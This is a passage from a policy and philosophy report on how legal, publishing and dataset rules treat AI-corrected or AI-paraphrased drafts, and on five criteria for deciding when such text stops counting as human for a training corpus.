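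A code of practice describes how providers can comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June and describes it as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking. Providers that don't sign still have to show by other means that they meet the legal duty, and can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

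Marks can disappear after text leaves the tool. If a program stores a mark in a file's metadata, copying a paragraph into a website's editor leaves the mark behind. The European Commission encourages websites and search engines to preserve marks but doesn't oblige them to. A page without a mark may therefore contain human text, text with machine edits exempt from marking, older machine text, or machine text that has lost its mark.

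Article 50(4) separately requires publishers to tell readers when they use AI to write or manipulate text on matters of public interest. This doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish an unlabelled article that a chatbot wrote almost entirely, as long as an editor checked it and took responsibility. That makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone answers for errors, even though the text is still mostly machine-written.

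### What copyright protects after a rewrite

The US Copyright Office looks at who controlled the expression. The second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concludes that using AI to assist a person's creativity does not prevent the result from being copyrighted, but that copyright does not cover material whose expression a person didn't sufficiently control. The Office considers each work separately and sets no percentage threshold.

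In the Office's view, prompts alone do not give enough control with present technology, because the same prompt can produce many different results. But if a person puts their own work into a system and it remains perceptible in the output, they keep the copyright in the perceptible part. In the report's example, an artist used an image generator to turn a drawing into a more realistic picture in which the drawing's outlines were still visible.

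When applied to prose, this principle clearly covers an article with corrected verbs as the writer's expression, but not a paragraph that a chatbot added. After a full paraphrase, most of the expression in the sentences comes from the model. The facts and ideas still come from the writer, but copyright has never protected those. The writer might keep a claim to the selection and order of the material, if that was creative enough and survived the rewrite.

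Copyright comes closer than most rules to a corpus builder's concern with who chose the wording, but it can also cover a text in which a person chose hardly any of the sentences. In 2024 the US Copyright Office registered a novel that Elisa Shupe had written with ChatGPT. The registration covered her selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated text, but not the sentences themselves. A corpus builder who accepted every book with a copyright registration would therefore include this novel.

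The US Copyright Office relies largely on what applicants report. Its 2023 guidance requires them to disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount, and an applicant who leaves it out risks losing the registration.

### Two rules for books

The Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, launched its "Human Authored" certification in January 2025. A book qualifies if a person wrote the text, though the author may have used AI for minor help such as checking spelling and grammar. The Guild is concerned with literary expression, so a manuscript paraphrased by AI should fail even if the author devised the plot and every scene. It is less clear how many fluency edits count as minor help.

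Authors confirm in writing that their book meets the terms and are then licensed to use the Guild's trademarked logo. Readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild doesn't use a detector to check the claim. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that one tool rated all ten of the Guild's own pre-ChatGPT articles at least 71% AI-generated. Two others made no mistakes, but the Guild still warns against basing a decision on a detector alone.

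Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who self-publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations, but not about "AI-assisted" content. Content is AI-assisted if the author created it and then used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it. Content created by an AI tool counts as AI-generated even if the author edited it substantially afterwards.

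Amazon classifies content by who first created it and sets no limit on later changes. A paraphrase of a writer's own manuscript arguably refines or improves it, so it would count as AI-assisted. If the tool also invents a scene, that scene should count as AI-generated, although Amazon's definition doesn't address new passages that result from an edit.

Amazon and the European Commission treat machine translation differently. An author who has a model translate her novel must tell Amazon that the new edition is AI-generated, but the EU guidelines don't require the translation tool's provider to mark its output. Each rule is reasonable for its purpose. Amazon collects information about how books on its platform were made, while the EU wants readers to be able to recognise artificial content that might mislead them.

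### Wikipedia's limit on copy-editing

The strictest of the publishing rules is English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with language models, in the version its volunteer editors adopted in March 2026. It bans using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for copy-editing and translation. Editors may ask a model to suggest "basic copyedits" to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline also warns that models can go further than the user asked and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

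Under this rule, the draft must be the editor's own, the change must be basic, and a person must review each suggestion. Correcting "since ten years" to "for ten years" passes easily. Replacing "like it very much" with "really enjoys it" is doubtful because the change is small but unnecessary. Paraphrasing the whole sentence fails because it is a rewrite.

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of an article, so other editors can see what changed between two versions, but not what happened before the first save. An editor who pastes in a paragraph that a chatbot has reworked leaves the same record as one who pastes in a paragraph they typed elsewhere. The guideline also tells editors not to impose sanctions because of writing style alone, since some people write like a language model.

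Wikipedia's guideline matters to corpus builders because training sets commonly include Wikipedia. In articles that follow the guideline, people still chose most of the wording, unless an editor used the exception for translation. Editors worked under looser rules before March 2026.

### What researchers may leave undeclared

Journal policies mainly concern who is responsible for a paper. *Nature* and the other journals in its group require researchers to document their use of language models, but exempt "AI assisted copy editing". The exemption covers edits to human-written text that improve readability and style or correct grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. These edits may change wording, but they may not include "generative editorial work" or content that the AI creates by itself. A person must take responsibility for the final text, and the authors must agree that the edits reflect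 their original work.

Corrections and fluency edits clearly need no declaration under this policy. A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase might count as either an improvement in readability or generative editorial work, and the policy sets no threshold between the two.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a professional body for researchers in language technology, was more explicit in the policy for its 2023 conference. It treated using a model to paraphrase or polish an author's own content as similar to using Grammarly, spelling checkers and synonym dictionaries, which it had long accepted. But authors who used a model to write new passages, even routine ones such as descriptions of well-known concepts, had to say where and check them for accuracy.

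By the ACL's reasoning, a conference can tolerate this much rewording because reviewers judge a paper's ideas, methods and results, and a fluent paraphrase can help a researcher with weak English get a fair reading. The ACL warns authors in its policy that they may not notice when a tool changes their meaning. It was not concerned with whether the paper would be a good sample of human English.

### Instructions to people who write training data

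Companies that pay people to write examples for language models have the most direct reason to set rules on grammar tools, but they publish little on the subject. Annotation firms usually show their detailed instructions only to workers on a project. The documentation of datasets presented as human-written tends to mention generative AI in general but not Grammarly or paraphrasers.

Databricks, a data-software company, released one of the better-known examples, *databricks-dolly-15k*, in April 2023. Thousands of the company's employees wrote the dataset's approximately 15,000 instructions and answers. Databricks told them not to use generative AI or copy from websites other than Wikipedia. The rule depends on the kind of tool used, so it bars a paragraph from ChatGPT and, read strictly, also a comma that ChatGPT corrected. It doesn't mention grammar checkers, although Grammarly had added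 its generative assistant only weeks earlier.

The *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection that Cohere's research group organised, labels whether a contributor wrote a new prompt and answer or improved an existing pair. A builder who wants only text that began with a person can leave out the improved pairs. The label does not show whether the contributor used a grammar checker or paraphraser.

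Instructions alone do not keep workers from using AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They used a detector and the workers' keystrokes to estimate that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46% of the summaries. In a follow-up study, the estimated share was about 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made doing so harder, for instance by blocking copy and paste.

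Those measures work best against chatbots in another window. A browser extension such as Grammarly changes the text in the box where the worker types, so a ban on pasting may not affect it. Recording both the keystrokes and every state of the text could reveal such changes, because words would change without matching key presses. The buyer would still need a written rule on which changes to accept.

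### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to a draft that a person wrote. Where a rule doesn't name one of the four kinds of change, the entry for that change is the most plausible reading of the rule's wording.

| Rule | What decides | Minimal correction | Fluency edit | Paraphrase | Rewriting that adds content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Whether the change materially affects meaning, style or intent | No mark | No mark if minor | Mark, on the stricter reading | Mark |
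| US Copyright Office, 2025 | Who controlled the expression | Writer's work | Mostly the writer's work | New wording unprotected, structure possibly protected | Added text unprotected |
| Authors Guild, 2025 | Who wrote the text | Allowed | Allowed if minor | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Amazon, 2023 | Who first created the content | AI-assisted | AI-assisted | AI-assisted | Added passages AI-generated |
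| Wikipedia, 2026 | Whether the change is a basic copy-edit without new content | Allowed after review | Doubtful | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| *Nature* journals | Whether the AI improved the text or generated content | No declaration | No declaration | Unclear | Declaration |
| ACL, 2023 | Whether the AI supplied new content | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disclosure and checking |
| Databricks, 2023 | Whether the tool was generative AI | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |

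All the rules based on the type of change accept minimal correction, and none treats added content as ordinary editing. Databricks is an exception on minimal correction because its instruction depends on the software used.

### Which rules transfer to a corpus

Wikipedia's guideline is the easiest to adapt because it limits what a model may contribute to the wording but still allows corrections. A builder would have to add a rule on fluency edits and drop the exception for translation. The EU's definition of standard editing could serve as a looser version if the builder also excluded translation and judged all rounds of editing together rather than separately. The Authors Guild's rule leads to much the same result as Wikipedia's but gives less guidance on borderline cases.

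The other publishing rules serve different purposes. The ACL and the *Nature* journals decide what researchers must disclose and who deserves credit for a paper, and a researcher can take full responsibility for sentences a model worded. The Copyright Office decides who owns what. Its idea of control over expression helps in thinking about authorship, but its officials apply it to one work at a time, and no corpus builder could do that for millions of pages. Amazon's distinction would suit a corpus only if the builder cared about where the content came from and not who chose the words.

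Even the rules that transfer depend on having the draft, so they are practical mainly for text a builder commissions. A contract could allow a checker to correct errors, forbid paraphrasers and chatbots, and require writers to reject suggestions that reword a correct sentence. It could also make them submit the draft with the finished text, so the buyer can compare the two instead of relying on a promise.

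## Five criteria for when a corrected draft stops being human text

A buyer who has both the draft and the finished text can see every change but still has to decide which ones matter, and there is little agreement on that. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) found no consistent definition of the text detectors are meant to identify, and most definitions were broad enough to include paraphrase and translation. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) argues that there may be several boundaries between human and machine text, because a document's ideas, structure, words and revisions can each come from a different source.

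Five criteria cover most of the positions that people hold or imply. On these views, a corrected draft stops being human text when:

- the writer used a generative model
- the amount of change passes a threshold
- the tool, not the person, chose the wording
- the ideas are no longer the person's
- the changes defeat the builder's reason for wanting human text

Published sources rarely state these views as arguments, so the numbered premises below are reconstructions. Objections, replies and worked examples without a named source are original to this report.

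### Cases for testing the criteria

- A rule-based checker changes "have" to "has" in one draft, and a language model makes the same change in an identical draft.
- A writer accepts 300 suggestions from a language model, one at a time, in a 1,000-word article. Each replaces a correct word with another. A second writer accepts a full rewrite of the same article with one click and gets exactly the same text.
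- A human copy-editor makes the same 300 changes.
- A chatbot suggests a sentence, and the writer retypes it by hand.
- A text passes through a tool seven times. Each time the tool changes a random 10% of the words, so it never touches about 48% of them (0.9 to the seventh power).

In most of these cases, two different writing processes produce the same finished text. A rule that labels the text according to the process can't be enforced with a detector, which analyzes only the text.

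### Whether the writer used a generative model

1. A human-only corpus should contain no text that a language model produced.
2. A generative model that corrects a draft produces the whole new version, including the words it leaves unchanged.
3. Therefore a draft that a generative model has corrected does not belong in the corpus, however small the correction.

In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) include this view as the strictest of three levels of detection. Level 1 covers every text that AI helped to create, and they recommend it where the rules forbid any AI assistance. Level 2 covers texts whose content came from AI, and level 3 covers only texts that a model wrote from scratch.

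*Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of detection research, uses an even broader definition that includes any text a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Taken literally, this includes a page on which a 1990s spelling checker corrected one typo. The definition was made broad to cover all the relevant research, so it is no guide to what a corpus should contain.

The two "have" drafts are a problem for premise 1. They are identical after correction, so a model would learn the same thing from either. The premise therefore excludes one of them because of a difference that can't affect training. The difference can't pass on hidden preferences either, because a model transmits those through its choice of words, and both tools produced "has".

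A defender of the rule can reply that using a generative model does no damage in itself but is a useful warning sign. Models asked to fix grammar often change correct text too, and paid writers will find "no chatbots" easier to follow than a limit on needless changes. This is a good reason for the rule when a builder can control the writers' software but can't compare versions of the text. It is much weaker for web text, because writers often can't tell whether an underlined suggestion came from a rule-based checker or a generative model. A builder who has both versions can check the changes directly instead.

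### Whether the amount of change passed a threshold

1. A finished text is human to the extent that it keeps what the person wrote.
2. Every change by a tool reduces that extent.
3. Below some level, too little of the person's writing is left for the text to count as human.
4. Therefore a corrected draft stops being human text when the changes pass that level.

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) propose that researchers develop a measure of how well a paraphraser preserves authorship, with a threshold beyond which the author changes. They don't specify the threshold. Their title, *A Ship of Theseus*, refers to an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank.

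The text that goes through a tool seven times shows why the threshold should apply to the total change. In a text of 1,000 words, the tool would leave about 478 untouched and change 372 once, 124 twice and 26 three times or more. A builder who allowed 15% and checked each pass separately would approve all seven, although the tool had changed more than half the words.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because it treats a corrected error as a loss. Suppose a dyslexic writer misspells 25 words in a 100-word paragraph and a spelling checker corrects them all, giving an edit ratio of 0.25. Another writer lets a model replace 15 correct words with synonyms in a paragraph of the same length, for a ratio of 0.15. A limit of 0.2 would exclude the first paragraph and admit the second, although the dyslexic writer chose every word of the corrected paragraph.

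The threshold can be repaired by counting only needless changes:

needless change = (all word changes − changes that a minimal correction needs) / words in the longer text

The dyslexic writer's paragraph now scores 0 and the other still scores 0.15. But somebody has to decide which changes were necessary, and human annotators often disagree about that. The new formula also turns the threshold into a measure of who chose the words, because fixing a misspelling keeps the writer's word while a needless synonym replaces it.

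### Whether the tool chose the wording

1. Human text is text whose wording a person chose.
2. If an error has only one reasonable repair, a tool that makes it is not choosing the wording.
3. If a phrase could have stayed as it was or changed in several ways, a tool that supplies the new phrase has chosen the wording.
4. Therefore a corrected draft stops being human text when tools have supplied too much of the wording that was open to choice.

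US copyright law comes close to this view because it protects only expression that a person sufficiently controlled. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), on the design of writing tools, warns that long suggestions can leave users approving text instead of writing it. It recommends limiting suggestions to about one sentence and having users accept them in small steps.

The writer who accepted 300 suggestions one at a time could object to premise 3. She read each suggestion and could have refused it, so she thinks she chose the words, as she would have with a thesaurus. The writer who accepted them all with one click may have read none of them. But if her care made the article human, his identical article would need a different label, and the builder would again be separating texts that have the same effect on a model.

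The best answer to her objection is that approving a phrase is different from supplying it. The Copyright Office took a similar position on prompts. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reports that the Office rejected "authorship by adoption" alone, because someone who keeps revising a prompt until the output is acceptable is only "re-rolling the dice". The comparison is limited because a person who prompts a model may not have written a draft.

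Suppose 1,000 writers type "like it very much", and 20 of them would change it to "really enjoy it" when revising alone. A tool then suggests this change to all 1,000, and 600 accept. Each of the 600 chose freely, but the new phrase is now 30 times as common in the corpus as it would have been without the tool. A model trained on these texts would learn the tool's bias toward the phrase along with the writers' own preferences.

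On this reading, both writers get the same verdict, because the tool supplied 30% of the words in each article. Reviewing suggestions one at a time still helps in practice, since it gives writers more chances to reject them and keep more of their own words.

Retyping a chatbot's sentence makes no difference either, because the chatbot still wrote it. A writing log would not show where the sentence came from, so the builder would need the chatbot conversation. Any words the writer changed while retyping would be hers.

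### Whether the ideas are still the person's

1. A text belongs to the person who supplied its claims, arguments and examples.
2. Correction, fluency editing and faithful paraphrase leave these unchanged.
3. Therefore a corrected draft remains human text until a tool adds, removes or alters a substantial part of the content.

*CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this criterion to 315,535 reviews of scientific papers, collected for training detectors. A human-written review keeps the label "Human" after a language model polishes it, or even translates it into Chinese and back into English. If the model cuts redundant parts and adds criticisms that the reviewer missed, the label becomes "Mix". Bao, Rong and colleagues make the same distinction. They rate AI wording of human content as low risk because it mainly affects the reading experience, and AI content as high risk because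 it may be false or biased.

This is sensible for a conference that wants to know whether a reviewer judged the paper. It works less well for a training corpus, because a language model learns from the words. Llama and Qwen2.5 made the 35,060 back-translated reviews in the collection, so a new model trained on those reviews would learn largely from the two models' English, even though the opinions came from human reviewers.

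Premise 2 is also not fully secure. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that models asked only to polish a review can add new content if the reviewer uploads the paper under review or doesn't tell the model to keep the review's content. A builder who relies on the word "polished" would need to know what documents and instructions the writer gave the model.

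Still, the source of the ideas matters to some developers, who may want a new model to learn facts and arguments from people, without the mistakes of an older model. The criterion also covers documents that Schnell describes, in which a person wrote the text but a model supplied the ideas. Such a document could pass a test of wording because it contains no machine-written words.

Tracing where ideas came from is hard, though. If a writer starts from a chatbot's outline, the draft already contains the machine's ideas, and comparing it with the finished text won't reveal them. The criterion is therefore most useful alongside a limit on how much of the wording a tool may supply.

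### Whether the changes defeat the purpose

1. A builder excludes machine text for a reason, such as keeping another model's habits out.
2. A change to a draft is a ground for exclusion only if it works against that reason.
3. Whether it does depends on the kind of change and on how common such changes are in the corpus.
4. Therefore a corrected draft should no longer count as human text for a corpus if admitting drafts with changes like these would defeat the builder's reason.

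Tripto and colleagues similarly argue that paraphrasing should leave authorship unchanged where content matters most, as in a scientific article, but that heavy paraphrasing should change it where style matters most, as in AI detection. Schnell also accepts that different policies may reasonably put the boundary in different places. Neither source extends this idea to training data.

Someone might object that no single document can defeat the purpose of a corpus with a billion documents. That is true, but a builder doesn't admit documents by separate decisions. The builder sets a rule, and the rule lets in every document of the same kind. If documents are about equally long, its effect is easy to estimate:

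tool-chosen share of the corpus = share of documents edited × average share of tool-chosen words in them

A builder who could tolerate 2% tool-chosen words overall might accept a corpus in which half the documents had 4%, or one in which a tenth had 20%. The formula can't show that 2% is the right figure, and no experiment has established what the right figure is.

A more serious objection is that the criterion tests whether a text suits a particular corpus rather than whether it is human. A linguist who studies spelling mistakes has no use for a letter that the writer's sister corrected, but the letter is surely human text. The best reply is to accept this and separate "human" from "suitable for this corpus". The builder needs to know whether a text is suitable, and leaving out an unsuitable text doesn't accuse anybody of using AI. The drawback is that "human-only" will mean different things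 for different corpora, so a builder who uses the term would have to publish the exclusion rule and the reason for it along with the data.

### The verdicts on the test cases

The table uses a limit of 20% for both the amount of change and the share of words that a tool chose. It is for a builder who wants to keep out a model's writing habits, and it covers only edits that don't change the meaning.

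| Case | Generative model used | Amount of change | Who chose the wording | Whose ideas | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes "have" to "has" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Model changes "have" to "has" | Exclude | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 300 suggestions, one at a time | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Keep | Exclude |
| Same result in one rewrite | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Keep | Exclude |
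| Copy-editor makes the same 300 changes | Keep | Exclude, unless only changes by tools count | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| One retyped chatbot sentence in a long article | Exclude | Keep | Keep | Keep, unless it adds a central idea | Keep |
| Seven passes through a language model | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Keep | Exclude |

The entries in the last column depend on the builder's purpose. A builder who wanted a record of people's uncorrected grammar would have reason to exclude a text even for the rule-based change from "have" to "has".

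### A copy-editor who makes the same changes

The copy-edited article is identical to the two articles that a model edited, so it would have the same effect on a model in training. Keeping it and excluding the others may therefore seem inconsistent, and for a single document there is no answer to that objection.

The difference between copy-editing and model editing appears over many documents, because many copy-editors vary more than one model does. A builder can therefore admit copy-edited articles and exclude model-edited ones as groups, even if a few texts in the two groups match. Because this policy applies to sources, it can be unfair to a particular document.

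Copy-editing goes well beyond minimal correction. Park and colleagues describe the 25 pages of guidelines that Wordvice's editors follow. The editors may improve clarity, change words and restructure sentences as well as fix grammar, provided they keep the author's meaning. In a sample of 6,000 documents, they made a median of 196 edits per document but changed the median length by only 6.5 words.

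If a strict limit on the amount of change also applied to human editors, it would probably remove many of these documents and much published prose. Shared guidelines presumably make a company's editors more alike than a random group of people would be, so the difference between editors and software is one of degree.

### Why small steps do not remove the line

Any limit invites the complaint that one more change can't make a difference. Written out, the complaint looks like a proof that there is no limit at all:

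1. A draft in which a tool has changed no words is human text.
2. If a text with n changed words is human text, so is the same text with n + 1 changed words.
3. Therefore a text in which a tool has changed every word is human text.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the classic version. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap.

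The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a tool chose every word of a text, and the writer's words are restored one at a time. If a single word never makes a difference, the text is still not human once every word is restored, even though it is now the untouched draft. The same reasoning therefore implies both that a complete rewrite is human text and that an untouched draft isn't. However harmless each step looks, something must be wrong with the premise that one more word never matters.

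Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. On the epistemic theory, a vague term has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one of the steps does cross it. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways to make the term precise. Each way puts the boundary somewhere, so it is true that some step crosses it, but no particular step definitely does.

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists a third popular approach, the degree theory of truth. On this theory, "this is human text" can be partly true. If 1,000 changes take a text from fully human to not human at all, each might lower its degree of truth by 0.001. The claim that one more change makes no difference is then almost true every time, even though the 1,000 changes together lower the degree from 1 to 0.

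None of these theories implies that a complete rewrite is human text. A corpus builder doesn't have to choose between them, because a rule can set a line that ordinary language leaves open. An exam pass mark of 50 is useful even though nobody thinks a student with 49 knows much less than one with 50. The builder still needs a reason for putting the line in one region of the scale rather than another. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that the boundaries of vague terms shift with the speaker's interests, which fits the view that the builder's purpose should decide where the line goes.

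Some steps also change a text much more than they seem to. Tripto and colleagues trained a program to recognise which of seven sources, one human and six language models, had written a text. Its average F1 score was 0.77 on the original texts and 0.33 after ChatGPT had paraphrased them once. A second paraphrase lowered the score only to 0.31, and a third to 0.29. When the researchers counted ChatGPT as the new author, the first paraphrase reduced the score by an average of 6.9% instead of 57.1%, so the paraphrased texts evidently resembled ChatGPT's own writing. The study used 2023 models, and most of its sources were machines, but it suggests that most of the loss of an author's style happens in the first full paraphrase.

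Smaller edits have a more gradual effect. Tang and colleagues compared 936 human drafts and their AI-edited versions with model-generated texts. Their detector distinguished the unedited drafts from the generated texts with an AUC of 0.935. The AUC fell to 0.881 for versions with an edit ratio of 20 to 40%, to 0.823 for 40 to 60%, and to 0.777 for 60 to 80%.

### Grades instead of a cut-off

With a cut-off of 0.20, a text that scores 0.19 gets the same label as an untouched draft, and one that scores 0.21 gets the same label as a fully generated page. A small measurement error can put either text on the wrong side of the cut-off. A graded label avoids this by storing the score and leaving the decision until later.

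Thai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.041 to separate human text from text with any AI involvement with one version of EditLens. With a threshold of 0.998, the same version was 94.3% accurate at separating fully generated text from everything else. The same scores could therefore serve both someone who wants no AI at all and someone who objects only to complete generation.

A builder could avoid a cut-off by giving each text a training weight of 1 minus its score. A text with a score of 0.1 would count nine-tenths as much as an untouched one, and an error of 0.02 in the score would change the weight by only 0.02. But every paraphrased page with a score below 1 would still have a little influence, so a builder with a strict purpose would want to remove the highest-scoring texts completely.

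A single grade can also hide whether the machine supplied the wording or the ideas, which is the difference that matters most. Suppose two essays both score 0.5. In one, a model reworded a person's argument, and in the other, a person reworded a chatbot's. A builder worried about machine phrasing would want the second essay, and one who wants human ideas would want the first. Another reason for caution is that Shan and colleagues found that edited text is not simply halfway between human and generated text in style.

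Separate grades for wording and ideas would solve this problem. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) similarly notes that, in academic publishing, a statement that authors used AI to prepare a manuscript does not distinguish corrected language from help with the concepts.

Separate grades could describe how Schnell's own article was written. He chose the problem and the direction of the argument. GPT-5.6 Pro connected his question to statistical decision theory, proposed structures and wrote parts of early drafts. He then rewrote most sections and occasionally asked another model to edit the language of the rewritten text. The wording might get a low grade for machine involvement, and the ideas and structure a higher one. He can answer the question in his title, though "not with one bit", because he kept track of this history.

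### Whose writing a strict rule removes

A ban on generative tools would affect some writers more than others. Geng and Poibeau point out that a non-native speaker might use a language model to translate, rephrase or refine a manuscript based on original research. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are by second-language writers, and 60% of these writers used such a tool, compared with 20% of the others. A ban would leave 40 documents by second-language writers and 720 by others. The second-language share would fall from 10% to about 5%, and the writers who remained would mostly be those who needed no help or could get it from a person.

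Enforcing the ban with a poor detector could make this worse. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. A filter based on those detectors would have discarded most of the original essays and kept most of the edited ones.

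These detectors are out of date, and the problem is avoidable. Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test. They reported almost perfect results and no sign that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers. A corpus builder would have to test a detector on the kinds of writers in the corpus before trusting it.

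There seems to be little research on how such rules affect dyslexic writers, but the likely effects follow from what each criterion counts. A limit on the total amount of change would be hardest on them, because every corrected misspelling adds to the total. A ban on generative models would affect those who used a chatbot to correct their spelling, but not those who used an ordinary checker. The wording criterion should usually allow spelling corrections, because the writer normally had one particular word in mind. It would still exclude text that a dyslexic or second-language writer had asked a model to rewrite in whole paragraphs, and only the ideas criterion would count that text as human.

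The criteria that are fairer to these writers also require the builder to know more:

| Criterion | What the builder must know | What it mainly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model used | Which software made each change | All text from writers who used a model, even for a comma |
| Amount of change | The draft from before any tool changed it | Drafts with many errors, and heavy rewrites |
| Who chose the wording | The draft, the source of each change, and which changes were necessary | Paraphrases and heavy fluency editing |
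| Whose ideas | The draft, and any help the writer had before starting it | Text with machine-made claims, arguments or examples |
| Purpose | The draft, the reason for the corpus, and how common each kind of edit is | Whatever works against that reason |

A corpus builder who has the draft can often use it in place of the finished text and avoid excluding the writer. This would preserve a second-language writer's own phrasing, including errors that a linguist might want to study. The writer would have to agree, and some people use these tools because they don't want anyone to see their mistakes.
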